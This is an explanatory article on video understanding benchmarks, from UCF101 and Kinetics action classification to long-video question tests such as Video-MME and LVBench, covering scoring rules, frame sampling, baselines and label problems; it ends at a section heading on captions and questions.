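# Video understanding benchmarks, from short action clips to hour-long reasoning tests

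## What a video benchmark consists of

A video understanding benchmark is a fixed set of footage, tasks and answers for measuring how well a computer program understands video. Every laboratory runs its program on the same footage and scores it by the same rule, so the results are comparable, at least in principle. Shared tests go back at least to 2004. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) lists one from that year, KTH, which has 600 clips of actors performing six actions in front of a static background. By 2012 the usual task was to name the action in a few seconds of YouTube video. By 2024 researchers were asking programs questions about films and matches of an hour or more, and by 2026 about weeks of recording.

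The programs being tested have also changed. In 2012 they were classifiers, which learn a fixed list of labels from training clips and then give each new clip one of those labels, so benchmarks of the period came with their own training material. Most programs tested today are multimodal models, which are large language models (programs that read and write text) that also take images, video frames or sound as input. They can attempt any written question and need no training clips from the benchmark itself. *LVBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), a test on videos of half an hour or more, therefore has no training portion, and all 1,549 of its questions are for evaluation only.

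### The five parts

A benchmark has footage, a task, an answer key, a scoring rule and test conditions.

The footage is either trimmed or untrimmed. Trimmed video contains just the action, and a short piece of it is called a clip. The 13,320 clips of UCF101 last 7.21 seconds on average, and each shows one of 101 actions, from applying lipstick to pole vaulting. Untrimmed video also contains everything around the action, such as footage of the chef in a video about preparing pasta. *ActivityNet* (Caba Heilbron, Escorcia and colleagues, 2015) describes a collection of 849 hours of untrimmed video, of which only 68.8 hours show any of the 203 activities on its list.

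The same footage can be used for several tasks. With ActivityNet, a program may have to name the activity in a trimmed clip, name it in the whole video, or mark when it starts and ends. In newer benchmarks, the task is mostly to answer multiple-choice questions. The wrong options, called distractors, need to be written carefully. Wang and colleagues matched theirs to the right answer in length and format so that these features would not reveal which option was correct.

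A benchmark also needs correct answers. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, searched YouTube for videos of 400 actions and accepted a clip once three paid workers had confirmed that it showed the action. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, instead gave workers a description, such as "dropping something into something", and had them film it. Neither method produces perfect labels. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that a clip of a person texting while driving probably has only one of the labels "texting" and "driving a car", so a program that gives the other is marked wrong.

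The simplest scoring rule is top-1 accuracy, the share of items on which the program's first choice is correct. Kay and colleagues think top-5 accuracy, which counts an item as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses, is more suitable for their clips. For example, if a clip of someone texting while driving is labeled only "texting", a program that ranks "driving car" first still gets credit if "texting" is among its other four guesses.

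Scoring a program on when an activity happens requires a rule for near misses. Caba Heilbron and colleagues divide the time shared by the program's segment and the true segment by the total time the two cover. If a program marks seconds 10 to 30 and the activity runs from second 20 to second 40, the segments share 10 seconds out of 30. That overlap of 0.33 is a hit if the threshold is 0.3 and a miss if it is 0.5. From the hits and misses they compute mean average precision. The average precision for an activity is high when the program is more confident in its correct detections than in its false ones, and the final score is the mean over all activities.

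Free-text answers need a different scoring rule. *MT-Video-Bench* (Pan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations about a video rather than single questions. Each expected answer comes with five yes/no checks, and an automated judge marks which ones the model's reply meets.

Test conditions are whatever else can differ between two runs, such as how many frames the model receives, whether it also gets subtitles or sound, and how the researchers word the prompt. In *Video-MME*, a test on 900 videos between 11 seconds and an hour long, Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave one model 4 frames per video, another 10 and a third 384, and ranked them all in one list. They followed each model's official configuration and tried to use more frames where they could, so the differences in score are partly due to the inputs as well as the models. Anyone quoting a score also has to choose a condition.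 The research group Epoch AI uses accuracy without subtitles as the main figure on its *Video-MME* page.

### How a video reaches a model

A video is a sequence of still images called frames. UCF101 stores 25 frames per second, and at that rate an hour of video contains 90,000. Current multimodal models do not process all of them, so either the researcher or the software selects some, which is called frame sampling. The survey *Watch, Remember, Reason* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the full input as three parallel streams: the frames, the audio, and any accompanying text, such as subtitles or a transcript of the speech.

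A model reads its input in units called tokens, and its context window is the largest number of tokens that fits at once. According to Google's documentation for its Gemini models, the software samples one frame per second by default. Each frame takes up 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at higher resolution, and sound adds 32 tokens per second. A window of a million tokens therefore holds up to three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at higher resolution.

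The average video in LVBench lasts 4,101 seconds, a little over 68 minutes. Sampled at one frame per second and 258 tokens per frame, it takes up about 1,058,000 tokens, which exceeds a million-token window even without the audio or the question. At 66 tokens per frame, it takes up about 271,000 tokens and fits easily, but fine print and small objects are harder to make out.

Many models receive far fewer frames than that. A common budget is 64 for the whole video, which here means one frame every 64 seconds. A ten-second event then has about a 16% chance (10 in 64) of containing a sampled frame, and only events of at least 64 seconds are certain to contain one. With 512 frames, the spacing shrinks to 8 seconds and the ten-second event is certain to appear, but only in one or two stills, which may not be enough to tell what happened. How much this matters depends on the question's temporal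 certificate, the shortest part of the video that is enough to confirm the answer.

The same 64 frames are generous for a short clip, giving about nine frames per second for an average UCF101 clip of 7.21 seconds. One frame per second may be thorough for a film, but it would leave only four frames of an average clip from Something-Something (the usual name for Goyal and colleagues' dataset), and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate. Frame counts and sampling rates therefore mean little without the length of the videos.

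Subtitles take far fewer tokens than frames. The long videos in Video-MME average 41 minutes, and their subtitles average about 6,500 words. Sampling a video of that length at one frame per second, with 258 tokens per frame, would take about 636,000 tokens. Google now offers agentic video processing, in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load instead of receiving frames at a fixed rate.

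### What to compare a score with

A score of 60% can be poor or impressive. It depends on several reference points, and a careful benchmark paper reports most of them.

The lowest is the chance level, the score that random picking would earn. With *n* options it is 1/*n*: 25% for four options, 20% for five, 12.5% for eight. For a choice among the 400 actions of Kinetics it is a quarter of one percent. Chance also inflates scores well above the bottom of the scale. If a model truly knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it will score

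*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

on average. A model that knows half the answers thus scores 62.5% with four options, 60% with five and 56% with eight. The formula is a simplification, since a model that can rule out two distractors does better than random on the remainder. It does show why nobody should compare a percentage from a four-option test directly with one from an eight-option test.

A model can score below chance on a multiple-choice benchmark if it doesn't choose one of the options. Wang and colleagues found that 20.9% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers on LVBench were not one of the four options, such as a reply that it could not answer. Random guessing would have got a quarter of those questions right on average.

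The human baseline is the score that people reach on the same items. It is rarely 100%; on LVBench, for example, it is 94.4%. Some of the missing points may come from lapses of attention, and some from bad questions or errors in the answer key, which no model can be expected to get "right". The score also depends on who the people were. In *Video-MME-v2* (2026), human accuracy is 94.9%, but the reviewers who answered the questions had also been checking them for mistakes, so people new to the questions would probably do a little worse.

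The text-only baseline is the score of a model that receives the question and the options but no video. If this score is well above chance, some questions can be answered from general knowledge or clues in the wording. Fu and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest achievement of Argentina's number 10 in 2022, which a football fan could answer without the video.

The single-frame baseline is the score of a model that receives one still image from the video. If the model does nearly as well with one still as with the whole video, the test measures image recognition. For example, a still of a green table with coloured balls on it is enough to identify "billiards shot". Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, found that a model trained on single frames could beat methods trained on many. At test time they pooled the results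 from several frames without using their order, so their test was slightly looser than the strict baseline. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (2022) introduced an "atemporal probe", a model built to estimate how much of a video test can be solved by image understanding alone. The share was often large, even for tests designed around complex events.

Wang and colleagues ran their models on 0, 1, 4, 8 and 50 frames of each video, and finally on one frame per second, all in one experiment. The 0-frame and 1-frame runs gave them both baselines.

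### Why researchers replace a benchmark

The most common complaint about an old benchmark is that it is saturated, meaning the leading systems score so close to the human baseline, or to each other, that the test no longer distinguishes between them. *Video-MME-v2* cites this as the reason for a new benchmark, arguing that existing tests are approaching saturation while the models remain much weaker than their scores suggest.

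Benchmarks saturate before scores reach the maximum because every score carries some noise. If a system would correctly answer 90% of all possible questions of a given kind, its score on a sample of 2,700, the size of Video-MME, will usually fall within about 1.1 points of 90, depending on which questions are included. The real margin is wider, since Video-MME asks three questions about each video and a confusing video can lead to errors on all three. Two systems at 90.0% and 90.8% are therefore tied for most purposes, and when the top five scores are that close together, their order means very little.

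A benchmark can also fail when programs get high scores by using a shortcut. Goyal and colleagues built their dataset partly for this reason. They argued that in the action tests of the time, a single image from the video was often enough to predict the label fairly accurately, so a program could do well without learning anything about motion. To make single images less useful, their dataset includes groups of similar actions, such as putting something behind something and only pretending to.

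Other tests remain sound but no longer cover what people want systems to do. Wang and colleagues turned to long videos after models had become good at videos under a minute. Pan and colleagues wrote dialogues because earlier tests stopped at one question and one answer, whereas users ask follow-ups and change the subject. A benchmark can also be too small for the methods of its day. Kay and colleagues wrote of UCF101 and a similar set, HMDB-51, that "their usefulness is now expiring" because neither had enough clips or variety to train and test deep neural networks.

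Eight benchmarks from 2012 to 2026 give an idea of the range. Where the scoring rule is plain accuracy, it means top-1 accuracy.

| Benchmark | Year | Typical video length | Task | Scoring rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 2012 | 7 seconds | Name one of 101 actions | Accuracy over 25 train-and-test splits | Soomro and colleagues |
| ActivityNet | 2015 | Often 5 to 10 minutes, untrimmed | Name one of 203 activities; mark its start and end | Mean average precision | Caba Heilbron and colleagues |
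| Kinetics | 2017 | 10 seconds | Name one of 400 actions | Top-1 and top-5 accuracy | Kay and colleagues |
| Something-Something | 2017 | 2 to 6 seconds | Pick one of 174 descriptions | Top-1 and top-5 error | Goyal and colleagues |
| Video-MME | 2024 | 11 seconds to 1 hour, mean 17 minutes | Questions with four options | Accuracy, with and without subtitles | Fu and colleagues |
| LVBench | 2024 | Mean 68 minutes | Questions with four options | Accuracy | Wang and colleagues |
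| MT-Video-Bench | 2025, revised 2026 | Mostly under 15 minutes | Conversations, typically of 5 to 8 turns | Share of yes/no checks met | Pan and colleagues |
| Video-MME-v2 | 2026 | Mean 10 minutes | Linked questions in groups of four, eight options each | Group score, in which an isolated right answer earns little or nothing | *Video-MME-v2* |

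## Naming the action in a clip: UCF101, ActivityNet and Kinetics

In action classification, a program receives a trimmed clip and must pick the right class from a fixed list. It takes some frames from the clip and computes a number for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the program's answer. Suppose a clip shows a triple jump, and the program gives 0.48 to "long jump", 0.41 to "triple jump" and splits the remaining 0.11 among the other 398 classes. Top-1 accuracy counts this as wrong, just as it would if the program had answered "playing poker".

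Many networks process only a few seconds of video at a time, so their predictions are usually averaged over the clip. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, trained their network on 64 frames at a time, or 2.56 seconds of video. At test time they ran it over the whole ten-second clip and averaged its predictions. Such a network always picks one of its classes, even if the clip shows something else. The benchmark also supplies the training clips, so its makers have to decide which clips are for training and which are for testing.

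### HMDB51 and UCF101

By 2011 the older tests were too easy. On KTH, a set of six staged actions from 2004, 12 of 21 systems in one survey scored above 90%. Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues (2011) built *HMDB* to be harder. They asked students to mark every segment that showed a single, unambiguous action in digitized films, YouTube videos and other web footage. They kept the 51 actions with at least 101 clips each, from smiling and chewing to sword fighting, for a total of 6,766 clips. UCF101 followed a year later with about twice as many clips, all from YouTube, and half of its classes are sports.

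In both sets, several clips often come from the same video. UCF101's clips come from only about 2,500 videos, and Kay and colleagues mention seven clips of the same person brushing their hair, all from one video. If four of those clips were in the training set and three in the test set, a program could label the three test clips correctly by recognizing the person or the room.

Kuehne and colleagues therefore made three splits of HMDB51, each with 70 training clips and 30 test clips per class, and never put clips from the same video in both the training and test sets of a split. Researchers train and test once per split and average the three scores. For UCF101, Soomro and colleagues sorted the clips of each class into 25 groups that each share a background or actor, and recommended training 25 times, holding out a different group for testing each time. UCF101 also has three fixed splits,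 described in *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016), that keep each group entirely in training or test. These were the standard choice by 2017.

Each HMDB51 split has only 1,530 test clips, so a score of around 80% on one split has a margin of error of about two points either way. Some papers report results on only the first split, as Carreira and Zisserman's does in places, and small differences between first-split scores mean little.

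The first scores were low. Soomro and colleagues got 44.5% on UCF101 with a method typical of the time. It found points where the picture changed sharply in space and time, matched the area around each point to the nearest of 4,000 standard patterns, and classified the clip by how often each pattern occurred. A similar method got 20.4% on HMDB51, where chance is 2%.

Kuehne and colleagues also tested how well actions could be recognized without motion. Workers marked 14 body joints in every frame of 45 clips from an older set of nine sports actions. A classifier given the joint positions from a single frame was right more than 98% of the time. The same test on ten HMDB51 actions gave 35%, compared with 54% for motion features from the entire clip. The sports sample is tiny, but the result is unsurprising because an action like a golf swing has a distinctive pose. A crude description of the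 scene also predicted the sports actions slightly better than motion features did (60.0% against 58.6%), perhaps because swimming always happens in water and skiing mostly on snow.

### ActivityNet

HMDB51 and UCF101 contain only trimmed clips. ActivityNet also tests whether a program can find the activity in a longer video.

Caba Heilbron and colleagues took their classes from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US Department of Labor sorts more than 2,000 activities under 18 headings. They chose 203 activities from seven of the headings and kept the survey's four-level hierarchy, in which "polishing shoes" falls under the care of textiles, then housework, then household activities. They wanted the classes to better reflect how people spend their days. Americans spent an average of 1.7 hours a day on household activities and 18 minutes on sports, but the existing datasets were full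 of sports. This imbalance probably inflated programs' scores, since the researchers' own classifier scored 66.1% on trimmed sports clips and 33.9% on household ones.

To collect the videos, the researchers searched the web for each activity, and paid workers removed videos that did not show it. Several workers then marked where the activity started and ended, and the researchers merged these marks.

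The first task is to name the activity in a whole video. A video can show more than one activity, so Caba Heilbron and colleagues used mean average precision instead of accuracy. Their best classifier reached 42.2% on whole videos and 50.2% on clips trimmed to the activity. The second task, often called temporal localization, is to find each activity and give its start and end. A predicted segment counts as correct if its overlap with the true segment reaches a threshold.

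Average precision takes a few steps to compute. Suppose the test videos contain four instances of "polishing shoes" and a program reports five segments. Ranked by the program's confidence, they are a hit, a miss, a hit, a hit and a miss. At each hit, precision is the share of segments so far that were hits: 1/1 at the first, 2/3 at the third, 3/4 at the fourth. The program never found the fourth instance, which counts as 0. The average over the four instances is

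(1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.60.

The ActivityNet challenge, a yearly competition, uses a version that can give slightly higher scores because it replaces each precision with the highest one at that point or later in the ranking. The 0.67 becomes 0.75, so the average precision is 0.625. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all the activities.

The result depends on the overlap threshold. If the third segment overlaps the true one by 0.6, it is a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but a miss at 0.75, where the average precision falls to (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. The official score is the mean over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, according to *The ActivityNet Large-Scale Activity Recognition Challenge 2018 Summary* (2018). At 0.95, a segment for a one-minute activity fails if it starts more than three seconds late, even if it ends at the right time.

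In 2015 the best detector from Caba Heilbron and colleagues scored 9.7% at a threshold of 0.5. Relaxing the threshold to 0.1 raised this only to 12.5%, so the main problem was that the detector missed or misnamed activities, not that it placed their boundaries imprecisely. Later work used version 1.3, with 200 classes and about 20,000 videos, so its scores are not strictly comparable. At the 0.5 threshold, BMN reached 50.07% in 2019 and ActionFormer reached 54.7% in 2022.

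Some of the improvement came from the fact that most ActivityNet videos contain only one kind of activity, as one team in *ActivityNet Challenge 2017 Summary* (2017) noted. That team classified the whole video and gave that label to every segment it found. It also tested random segments, which matched 55.7% of the true ones with 100 guesses per video, averaged over the ten thresholds. The team's own method matched 73.0%. Many of the activities are evidently long enough to match by chance. Researchers later wrote questions about the same videos for a test called ActivityNet-QA.

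### Building Kinetics

None of these sets was big enough to train a large neural network from scratch, but Kinetics was meant to be. Its first version, Kinetics-400, has 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, with at least 400 clips for each of 400 classes. Kay and colleagues set aside 50 clips per class for validation (tuning and comparing programs) and 100 for testing.

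The Kinetics team assembled its list of actions from older datasets, the file names of motion-capture recordings and suggestions from crowdworkers. For each action, they searched YouTube for videos with matching titles. A matching video might be several minutes long, so they ran an image classifier over its frames, picked the two places where the action looked most likely, and took a ten-second clip centered on each.

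Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then watched each clip without sound and answered whether they could see a person performing the action. Each batch of 20 clips included two with known answers, and workers who got fewer than half of those right saw a warning. Up to five people judged each clip, and three had to say yes.

Keeping only one clip per video removed about 20% of the approved clips. YouTube users copy each other's footage into compilations, so the team compared the remaining clips by their visual features and removed near-duplicates, which cut another 15%. Finally, they trained classifiers on the data to see which classes got mixed up, and merged, split or deleted classes on that basis. "Skipping", for example, covered both skipping with a rope and skipping stones across water.

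Kinetics-600 had 495,547 clips, and Kinetics-700, released in 2019, had 650,317. Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* that they also searched for Kinetics-700 videos in French, Portuguese and Spanish. This raised Latin America's share of the clips from 3% in Kinetics-400 to 8%, but more than half still came from North America and only 1% from Africa.

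### Videos that disappear

The official release of Kinetics is a list of YouTube links with start and end times. When a user deletes a video or makes it private, the clip is gone for anyone who has not already downloaded it.

In *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020) counted the Kinetics-400 clips still online on October 14, 2020. They found 220,033 of the 246,245 training clips (89%) and 18,059 of the 20,000 validation clips. That is a loss of a little over 3% a year, in line with the 3% that Carreira and colleagues had estimated. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020) puts the loss at 5% a year, but its own counts (over 300,000 clips originally, about 280,000 left) work out to roughly half that.

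A program that gets 80% on the surviving 18,059 validation clips could have scored anywhere from 72% to 82% on the full set, depending on how it would have done on the missing clips. Those clips are probably not much harder or easier than the rest, so the real shift should be far smaller. But a shift of a few tenths of a point is quite plausible, and leading systems often differ by that little. The training sets differ too, which is harder to correct for.

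Smaira and colleagues responded with a new edition that brought the 123 rarest classes of Kinetics-700 up to at least 700 clips each. Others host more complete copies of the old sets. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) used one from the Common Visual Data Foundation. Two papers that report "Kinetics-400 accuracy" may therefore have used different clips, and readers can tell only if the authors say which copy they used.

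### Training on Kinetics, testing elsewhere

Kay and colleagues tested three standard designs on Kinetics. The first processes single frames in order with a network that keeps a memory of earlier frames. The second, the two-stream network, has one part that processes a still image and another that processes optical flow, which is the estimated movement of each point in the picture from one frame to the next. The third is a 3D convolutional network, whose filters span a few frames as well as an area of the image. The two-stream network did best, with 61.0% top-1 accuracy, and the first and third designs got 57.0% and 56.1%.

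The same two-stream network scored 92.5% on UCF101, so Kinetics was clearly harder. The 3D network did worse on UCF101 than on Kinetics, scoring only 51.6%, although UCF101 has a quarter as many classes. The 3D network had not been pretrained, and UCF101 was too small to fit its 79 million parameters.

Carreira and Zisserman wanted to know whether a network trained on Kinetics would do better on other datasets. Their model, I3D, starts from a network for still images and "inflates" it by turning each square filter into a cube. The filter's weights are repeated along the time dimension and divided by the number of repeats. A video that repeats a single image then produces the same output as that image did in the original network, so I3D starts with what the image network learned and then learns motion. They trained one copy on ordinary frames and another on optical flow, and averaged their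 predictions.

They then adapted the networks to UCF101 and HMDB51 in two ways. They either froze the network and trained only a new final layer for the new classes, or continued training the whole network, which is called fine-tuning. On the first split of HMDB51, I3D scored 66.4% without Kinetics, 79.7% frozen and 81.2% after fine-tuning. Since the frozen network achieved most of the gain, that part came from what it had learned on Kinetics rather than from further training on HMDB51.

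Averaged over the three splits, I3D reached 98.0% on UCF101 and 80.9% on HMDB51, beating the previous records of 94.6% and 70.3%. All the designs improved, but by very different amounts. On the first UCF101 split, the older two-stream network rose from 91.2% to 94.2%, and the 3D network rose from 51.6% to 79.9%.

The dataset's contribution is less clear. An earlier 3D network trained on Sports-1M, a collection of about a million sports videos, reached only 82.3% on UCF101. Carreira and Zisserman say the difference could be due to the better quality of Kinetics or simply to a better network.

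I3D misclassified only 2% of UCF101 clips, so no later design could beat it by more than two points. Researchers still use UCF101 and HMDB51, mostly as small datasets for testing what a network has learned from other data. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) is a recent example.

### Kinetics scores from 2017 to 2026

Accuracy on Kinetics-400 rose quickly at first, then more slowly. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018) introduced a network that processes the same clip at two frame rates, and one version reached 77.0% without first being trained on images. Transformers, the type of network used in large language models, became the leading approach from about 2021. The later figures below come from two leaderboards that collect published results, Codesota and HyperAI's *Action Classification On Kinetics 400*. The highest is for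 *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2024), a network trained on about 12 kinds of data, including video, sound, text and X-rays.

| Year | System | Top-1 accuracy on Kinetics-400 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Two-stream baseline | 61.0% | Kay and colleagues |
| 2017 | I3D | 74.2% | Carreira and Zisserman |
| 2018 | SlowFast (one version) | 77.0% | *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* |
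| 2021 | ViViT-H | 84.9% | Codesota |
| 2022 | InternVideo | 91.1% | HyperAI |
| 2024 | InternVideo2-6B | 92.1% | HyperAI |
| 2024 | OmniVec2 | 93.6% | HyperAI |

The top score on Wizwand's leaderboard is also 93.6%. Second place on HyperAI's list is 93.4%. With 20,000 validation clips, a score at this level has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the top two scores are effectively tied.

The table also mixes conditions. The first two scores are for the test set, while later papers mostly report the validation set. The amount of outside training data grew enormously over the period, so the rise in scores comes partly from more data and computing. Pre-training on other versions of Kinetics can even leak answers. The SlowFast paper warns that the Kinetics-600 validation set overlaps with the Kinetics-400 training set, so a network pre-trained on Kinetics-400 may be tested on some clips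 it was trained on.

Smaira and colleagues suggested in 2020 that Kinetics might become, as UCF101 had, a test of what networks learn from other data, and it has. Researchers now often freeze a video network trained on other material and train only a small classifier on top. Scores are lower this way. InternVideo2-6B gets 88.8% frozen, against 92.1% on the leaderboard. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InternVideo-Next*, reached 88.4% frozen with a much smaller network trained on 1.1 million unlabeled videos, compared with 400 million training items for InternVideo2-6B. In October 2026, *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) reported that a network called VANE beats V-JEPA 2.1, another video network, by 2.4 points on the same frozen test. Kinetics is still useful for comparing networks, but the comparison is now mostly about how well they learned without labels.

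### What is in the remaining errors

A model that scores 93.6% gets about 1,280 of the 20,000 validation clips wrong, though some of those answers are probably acceptable. Kay and colleagues listed the classes that their two-stream network mixed up most. It confused "strumming guitar" with "playing guitar" at a rate of 35%, although someone who strums a guitar is playing it, and "shooting basketball" with "playing basketball" at 32%. Other confusions on the list are real failures, such as swing dancing and salsa (36%), which Kay and colleagues think people can easily tell apart.

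The human check could not catch this sort of overlap, because workers judged only whether a clip showed one given action, and a clip that fits two labels passes under either. The program has to choose the single best label out of 400. The gap between top-1 and top-5 accuracy gives a rough idea of how often the right label was close. For the two-stream network it was 20 points (61.0% against 81.3%). Some of that gap comes from overlapping labels and some from ordinary uncertainty, and the figures do not separate them.

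Kim, Moltisanti and colleagues (2022), in *An Action Is Worth Multiple Words*, argue that the problem is common in action datasets because people disagree about where to draw the line between similar actions, such as jogging and running. They relabelled part of EPIC-Kitchens-100, a set of first-person kitchen videos, giving its clips several valid verbs instead of one. Doing the same for the Kinetics validation set would show how much of the remaining 6.4% error comes from the programs. Without that, it is hard to know whether 93.6% is close to the highest achievable score.

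Kinetics-700 may have noisier labels than the two earlier versions. I3D scored 68.4% on Kinetics-400 and 71.7% on Kinetics-600, but only 57.3% on Kinetics-700. Carreira and colleagues think the task got harder, but they also suspect that label noise contributed to the drop. They did the final cleaning of each class themselves for the first two versions. For Kinetics-700 they paid workers to do it, 16 thumbnails at a time, and the workers may not have tried as hard.

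The choice of actions leaves another gap. Carreira and colleagues admit that their method suits sustained actions, such as juggling or drumming, and works badly for actions with a beginning, a middle and an end. Workers confirmed 92% of the candidate clips for "busking" but only 0.19% of those for "opening letter", because busking usually fills nearly the whole video, while opening a letter takes a moment. Most classes with very low rates, including "dropping plates" and "getting out of a car", were left out of the dataset.

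Kinetics contains few actions in which something changes, and a single frame is often enough to recognize most of the actions it does contain. Averaging predictions from separate frames works well on Kinetics, although Carreira and Zisserman point out that a model that does this may not be able to tell a door opening from a door closing.

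## Does the order of events matter? Something-Something and single-frame tests

If a single frame of a clip shows a swimming pool, "swimming" is a good guess for the action. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* gives "diving" as an example of a label that programs could get from the pool in one frame. Objects help in the same way, since a clip with a trumpet is very probably "playing trumpet".

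Such clues are no help in telling a door opening from a door closing, and neither is averaging over frames. Suppose a program gives each of *n* frames a score and averages them:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

A program that adds up information from each frame gets the same sum in any order, so it gives a clip and its reversal the same answer. If a test contains both, and the program has to choose between "opening" and "closing", it will get exactly one of the two right. Ignoring order doesn't hurt it on "playing trumpet". Its score therefore depends mostly on which actions the test contains.

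### Acting out a template

Goyal and colleagues designed Something-Something so that the object would not give away the label. Workers acted out templates with objects they chose, typing the objects' names in place of "something", but the program has to predict only the template. A clip described as "Moving puncher closer to scissor" has the label "Moving something closer to something", and the same puncher could appear in a clip of someone picking it up or turning it upside down.

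Version 1 has 108,499 clips of 2 to 6 seconds, recorded by 1,133 workers. They entered 23,137 different object names, which Goyal and colleagues think refer to a few thousand distinct objects, allowing for variations in spelling and wording. Templates average about 620 clips, but "Holding something" has 986 and "Poking a hole into some substance" only 77. All of a worker's clips are in the same split (training, validation or test), so a program gains nothing by memorizing a worker's surroundings. Version 2 has 220,847 clips for the same 174 templates, according to *TEINet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019).

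Goyal and colleagues worried that even with the object's name hidden, a network could guess the action from the position of the hand, the overall speed or the shaking of the camera. To prevent this, they grouped similar templates and encouraged workers to film several from one group with the same object. One group includes poking an object so lightly that it hardly moves, hard enough to move it slightly, and hard enough to knock it over. Pretended actions work the same way. Someone who pretends to put a cup behind a box makes much the same hand movement as someone who does it, so the program has to keep track of the cup.

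In the first tests, a 3D network pretrained on sports videos got only 11.5% top-1 accuracy on all 174 templates, where chance is about 0.6%. Goyal and colleagues also tried two easier versions. With ten broad classes, a network that averaged features from separate frames got 45.3% and a 3D network got 52.5%. With 40 classes, which include more of the similar-looking actions, the scores were 20.8% and 33.8%, so the gap nearly doubled.

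### The same network with and without time

*TSM* (2018) allows a cleaner comparison between image and video networks, which usually differ in many ways. It starts from an ordinary image network that processes each frame separately and averages the results. The network represents each frame as a large set of features. TSM shifts some of these to the next frame and some to the previous one, so the calculation for frame 5 includes some features from frames 4 and 6. The shift adds no parameters or computation.

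On Kinetics, the shift raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 70.7% to 74.1%, a gain of 3.4 points. On version 1 of Something-Something, Liu and colleagues report that ResNet-50 scored 19.7% without the shift and 43.4% with it, a gain of 23.7 points. These gains don't measure the effect of order alone, because a network that can combine frames may also pick up things that no single frame shows clearly. But that benefit should be available on Kinetics too, where it evidently adds little.

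Martinez, Modolo and colleagues (2019), in *Action recognition with spatial-temporal discriminative filter banks*, even found an image network ahead of a 3D network on Kinetics, with 69.6% against 66.8%. In that quick test, the image network saw three frames from different parts of the clip and the 3D network saw one 16-frame segment, so the image network may have done better because its frames covered more of the clip. With the usual, more thorough testing, their image network got 73.4% and the best earlier video network got 77.7%. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the labels. "Building cabinet" is specific enough that the objects identify it, while "plugging something into something" is not.

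### How much does motion add?

A low score for an image network might only mean that the network is weak. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) instead tested C3D, a 3D network that takes 16 frames at once. C3D had already learned from moving clips, and they removed the motion at test time.

The obvious way to remove motion from a clip is to copy one frame 16 times. When C3D was tested this way, its accuracy on single clips fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. Huang and colleagues argue that these drops exaggerate the importance of motion, for two reasons. C3D was not trained on frozen clips, so its accuracy could fall simply because the input was unfamiliar. The copied frame might also be a bad one, blurred or taken before anything happened.

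To fix the strange input, they trained a second network, without labels, to turn one frame into a plausible 16-frame clip. The invented motion contains no information about what really happened next, but it makes the input resemble the clips C3D was trained on. To avoid bad frames, they tried each candidate frame and kept the one on which C3D was most confident. With both changes, the accuracy loss shrank to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics.

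So real motion accounted for at most 6 of C3D's 79 points on UCF101. The loss was under one point for about 40% of UCF101 classes and 35% of Kinetics classes. Motion mattered least for "walking with dog", where the dog is a strong hint, and most for push-ups and juggling balls. The experiment measures only how much C3D used motion, and a better network might have used more.

Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Only Time Can Tell*, avoided this problem by testing people. They showed viewers the frames of a clip in random order and asked them to pick the action from 5 to 15 related ones. Because shuffled frames create a false impression of motion, they alternated the frames between the left and right halves of the screen, which made the clip look like a slide show. They compared the answers with those of viewers who saw the frames in order.

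Accuracy for ski jumping fell by 73 points because viewers confused it with other kinds of skiing. Accuracy fell by 67 points for playing cards, which looks like shuffling cards in stills, and by 47 for sneezing. Most classes lost little. The researchers counted a class as temporal if people usually recognized the normal clips and accuracy dropped by more than 40 points on Kinetics or 60 on Something-Something. They also added classes that viewers often chose by mistake. This gave 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes (8%) and 18 of the 174 Something-Something templates (10%).

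The two percentages understate the difference, since the threshold for Something-Something was stricter. Still, viewers could identify many of the templates from shuffled frames, even though Goyal and colleagues had tried to prevent this. People can often work out the order themselves. If some frames show a cup upright on a table and others show it lying on the floor, viewers can tell that it fell.

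The lists of temporal and static classes are also rough. In the preprint of the same study, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2019) put the template "Lifting up one end of something, then letting it drop down" in both lists. They also class yawning as static, although their opening example of a hard case is telling yawning, sneezing and crying apart.

The preprint also compares networks by subtracting their accuracy on 50 static classes from their accuracy on the 50 temporal ones. A network that processed frames separately did 1.1 points better on the temporal classes. I3D had the highest overall accuracy of the networks tested, 51.5%, and did 3.6 points better on the temporal classes, while a plainer 3D network with 50.5% overall did 5.2 points better, a difference that a ranking on Kinetics alone would not have revealed. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues suspect that I3D, which starts from the filters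 of an image network, leans towards classes in which motion is unimportant.

### Captions and questions

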